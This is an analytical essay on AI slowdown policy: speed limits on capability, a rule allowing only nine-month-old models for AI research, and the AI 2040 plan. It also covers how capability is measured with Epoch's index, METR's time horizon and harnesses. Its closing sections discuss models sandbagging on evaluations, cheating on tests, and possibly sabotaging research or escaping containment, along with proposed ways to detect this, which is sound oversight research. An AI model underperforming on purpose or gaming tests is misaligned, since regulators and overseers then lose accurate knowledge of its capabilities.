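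Below the quota, the firm stops if it learns something bad enough, because no tax or subsidy distorts that decision. The quota protects against what the paper calls weak optimism. A firm that develops a dangerous technology and sees no disaster becomes slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to keep going when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. If the only restraint is a steady tax on development, development can continue so long that the possible loss to society is unlimited. The argument applies well to AI catastrophe, since a long run without one is weak evidence of safety.

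The 2024 quota changes only when the regulator learns something about the technology, so it depends on capability alone. In the 2026 model, the regulator can learn just by waiting, so the maximum may rise after several years in which nobody scaled anything up. The speed limit therefore depends on both capability and date.

### Assumptions that AI strains

The 2026 model has one firm and no foreign rival, so no competitor can overtake the firm while it waits. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's level exactly and enforce the maximum. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them. They also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, because further scaling taught people a great deal and did no significant harm.

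Their result also relies on people surviving the discovery that a technology is harmful. The regulator can then hold the technology at its current level, which is useful if the harm grows gradually. But if an AI catastrophe happens only once, it could itself be how the regulator discovers the harm. Scaling up would then help only if smaller failures gave a warning first.

The main model leaves out safety research, but an extension allows a bad technology to become good over time. This is less likely at higher levels of the technology, because large-scale harm is harder to fix. When the regulator recalculates the plan to account for this, the speed limit still guarantees the best worst-case outcome, though that outcome may still be bad if safety research achieves little.

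### Research with old models or with weak models

The AI Futures Project proposes a rule that would slow progress by limiting which models companies may use for AI research. Its preferred version allows only models that finished training at least nine months ago. The alternative allows only models below a certain score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The age rule becomes stricter when AI advances faster. A nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the frontier if the frontier rises by 15 points a year, and about 34 points behind if it rises by 45. If progress stops, researchers have the best model within nine months, and the rule no longer restricts them.

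A fixed score does not adjust to the pace in this way. Suppose the government sets it at today's frontier. Researchers fall 15 points behind after four months if AI advances by 45 points a year, or after three years if it advances by 5. The restriction then remains until the government raises the score. The AI Futures Project thinks a permanently fixed level would be feasible for the United States alone only if it were fairly high.

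Under the formula for research speed in Gan's takeoff model, switching to nine-month-old models halfway through the 18-month takeoff would slow research by about a third. Switching at the end, when the frontier is rising fastest, would slow it by about 85 percent. These figures assume that capability rose at full speed until the switch. A rule in force from the start would have slowed that rise, so the old models would be less far behind the frontier.

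This pattern could make the age rule easier to pass. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect the rule to be a small burden, while people who fear a fast takeoff should expect it to slow one down. The AI Futures Project lists two other advantages. The rule delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors' goals. The public would also probably get to use a model before the company could use it for research, the reverse of what happens when companies keep their best models in-house.

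To enforce either version, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but it would drop the exemptions if companies used them to hide other work. Without the exemptions, safety researchers would have to use older systems to help them study the newest ones.

### When the extra time achieves nothing

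Gan simulated the age rule in a world where safety research produces no useful knowledge. There, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, from 75 percent to about 92 percent. However, he used a lag of 21 months because he wanted to compare rules that each delay the takeoff by a year under his usual assumptions. A nine-month lag would delay the takeoff less.

The rise comes entirely from state hazard, because Gan assumes that step hazard, which makes up half the hazard at full speed, stays the same when development slows. For the total to reach 92 percent, state hazard has to be about 2.6 times as large as at full speed. The lag causes most of its delay late in the takeoff, when the frontier would otherwise move fastest, so the world spends most of the extra months with the most dangerous systems.

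Fixed shares of computing power also delay the takeoff by a year in the same world, but they raise the chance of catastrophe by only 5.4 points. More of their delay comes early, when the systems are less dangerous.

Safety research that achieves nothing is an extreme case. Gan also tried ten versions of how safety research might work, and the lag's effect ranged from a 12-point rise in the chance of catastrophe to a 36-point fall. Fixed compute shares lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten, by 15 to 71 points. Delay late in the takeoff is more valuable if better AI makes safety research more productive, or if danger continues after the takeoff, so that the last lessons are still useful. The age rule is therefore riskier than it may seem for such a simple rule, because it slows AI most at the stage when waiting is most dangerous.

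### The pace in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for a joint American and Chinese slowdown, goes further and limits the capability of AI itself. The scenario describes what the group thinks governments should do, not what it expects. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes three stages in which capability rises at an uneven pace. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote this account; he contributed some of the plan's writing but speaks only for himself. First, the two countries bring almost all AI chips into data centres that each can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, when AI is about as able as the best human experts,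 the governments stop raising the ceiling and spend years using those systems for safety research.

The long stop comes at that level because secure data centres and constant monitoring might contain a system as clever as a top human expert, even if it tried to escape, but nobody expects them to contain a superintelligence. The plan therefore allows rapid progress through the levels thought to be controllable and requires a long stop before going beyond them.

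Alexander also explains why the governments don't wait much longer:

- Treaties break down. He mentions the nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia, which lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years.
- The plan's designers expect inspectors to miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
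- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a dangerous system that takes a huge data centre today may eventually need only a university's computers.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed-limit theorem comes from a model in which waiting delays benefits but adds no danger of its own. Waiting can add danger if a treaty is likely to collapse or a hidden project is likely to succeed, and a regulator might then have to raise the maximum even though nobody has learned anything reassuring.

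Outsiders would need a great deal of information to check that companies were keeping to such a pace. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outside groups can examine their work. In an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox, he and his colleagues give a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt something like the plan, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if they do. A 15 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.16, more than the 0.10 that the yearly halving schedule permits for all time.

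### Epoch's index

Every capability limit needs a measure, and the AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index or something like it. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each test, together with a slope α that describes how sharply scores on that test rise as models improve. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the published scores together. This lets it compare models scored on different tests, as long as enough other models have scores on overlapping sets of tests. It fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

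A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 percent, one 40 points above it 98.2 percent, and one 50 points above it 99.3 percent. The last 10 points of capability add only about one percentage point to the score, so an easy test barely distinguishes the best models from one another. The index needs a steady supply of harder tests to remain accurate at the frontier.

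Suppose a monthly risk ceiling halves with every 15 points on the index. Epoch AI puts recent progress at about 14 or 15 points a year, so the ceiling would currently fall at almost the same rate as one that halves every January. If progress were three times as fast, the ceiling would halve every four months. With a starting ceiling of 0.005 a month and smooth progress, the total permitted hazard would be 0.087 at the recent pace and 0.029 at three times that pace. If progress stopped, the ceiling would stop falling and the total would grow without limit, as it would under any monthly ceiling tied to capability.

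A small error in the index has little effect on such a ceiling but can make a limit on speed unusable. If a score is two points too low, the ceiling is about 10 percent too high. For a speed limit, an index rising at 15 points a year rises only 3.75 points in three months. If each reading typically has an independent error of two points, the difference between two readings typically has an error of about 2.8, so the pace measured over three months could easily be anywhere from 4 to 26 points a year. Over a full year, the range narrows to between 12 and 18.

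A regulator thus has to choose between a noisy measurement of how fast capability has risen recently and a more reliable one that arrives late. Setting a maximum capability level for each date, as in the speed-limit theorem, avoids subtracting one uncertain score from another.

A 15-point rise may also increase danger by different amounts at 130 and at 170. A general index can hide an uneven advance, such as a jump in a model's ability to do AI research while its other skills stay the same. The AI Futures Project suggests focusing the measure on risky abilities such as AI research. The score would then track danger more closely, but it would average fewer tests, so an error in any one of them would affect it more.

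### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a unit that is easier to understand. METR estimates how long a skilled person takes to complete each task in a set, mostly software tasks, and runs a model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. For example, if a model succeeds at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks, its horizon is about four hours.

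A natural rule, halving the risk ceiling each time the horizon doubles, could depend heavily on how cheating is scored. If a model sometimes exploits a weakness in a test instead of doing the task, its horizon might be 10 hours when cheating counts as failure but 160 hours, or four working weeks, when it counts as success.

The higher figure is 16 times the lower one, so the ceiling would differ by the same factor. If the ceiling were 0.01 a month at 10 hours, it would be about 0.0006 at 160 hours. A speed limit would have the same problem. If it allowed a horizon of 20 hours by that date, the model would be at half the limit under the lower figure and eight times the limit under the higher one.

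The gap can be that wide partly because METR has few very long tasks. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50 percent beyond them, and a few extra successes can move that point a long way. More long tasks would help, but METR would need to know how long skilled people take to do them, and finding out is slow and expensive.

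Both ways of scoring cheating are defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a failure seems fair. But finding a way around a test's rules also takes skill, and that skill is worrying in a system that might evade its developer's controls. Counting cheating as failure would also perversely loosen the risk ceiling for a model that cheated more, because its measured horizon would be shorter.

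A regulator could make the ceiling less sensitive by halving it only when the horizon rises eightfold. The ceilings set from the two readings in the example would then differ by a factor of 2.5 instead of 16. The ceiling would also respond more weakly to real progress, so this rule suits a measure that rises very fast better than one that rises slowly.

### Two scores for one model

Even without cheating, a score depends on the software around the model, called a *harness*. The harness passes the test to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls which earlier steps the model can still see. A model might solve 60 percent of a set of puzzles with the standard harness that assessors use for every company, but 95 percent with one its developer designed to help it keep track of earlier steps.

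Both tests use the same model, but if a risk ceiling were due to fall at a score of 90 percent, the choice of harness would determine whether it fell.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same help. The higher score, from the best available harness, is more relevant for judging danger, since the developer and perhaps its customers can use that software too. A regulator could use the standard harness to measure the pace of progress and the best available one to decide whether a model has crossed a milestone. A model's score on the best available harness would keep changing after training ended, so assessors would have to retest old models whenever the software improved.

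### Underperforming on purpose

All these errors can occur even when everyone wants an accurate result. If a high score brings a stricter limit, developers also have a reason to want low scores. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models do badly on tests of AI research ability, a practice known as *sandbagging*. A model might also sandbag without its developer's knowledge if it could infer that a good result would lead to restrictions.

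If the ceiling halves with every 15 points on Epoch's index, a company that hides 15 points doubles the hazard it may create. Under a limit of 15 points a year, hiding that many gives it a year's head start. If the rule limits the rise from one reading to the next, a company can also gain by inflating its score. It could train its current model on the test questions, which would let its next model score higher without breaking the limit. If the rule instead sets a maximum level for each date, inflating one model's score does not raise the limit for the next.

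The AI Futures Project recommends keeping some tests private. That stops a company from training a model on the exact questions, whether to raise its score or lower it. Private questions offer less protection if a model has learned to do badly at every task that looks like AI research, because it will do badly on them too.

For that case, the group proposes that assessors give the model extra training on AI research tasks. If the model is hiding the ability, training that rewards good work should bring it out quickly, whereas a model that lacks the ability should improve more slowly. The extra training can also raise an honest model's score by teaching it something new. Assessors would therefore have to treat every company's models the same way, or the honest ones would seem to be advancing faster.

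Another proposal is to have AI auditors search a company's research records, which are too extensive for people to check by hand, for signs that it trained a model to underperform ("sandbagging"). However, this method depends on complete records and on auditing systems that have not been trained to underperform themselves. The AI Futures Project thinks assessors could probably detect sandbagging by combining such methods. Auditors would also need to see test results for models that a company uses only internally, since those would be the easiest to leave out.

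The nine-month rule avoids most of this trouble because it depends on a date instead of a score, so a company gains nothing by making a model look weak. The company would have a reason to argue about when training finished, for example by training an old model further and still calling it old. It could also put better software around a model that really is nine months old to get more research out of it without breaking the rule.
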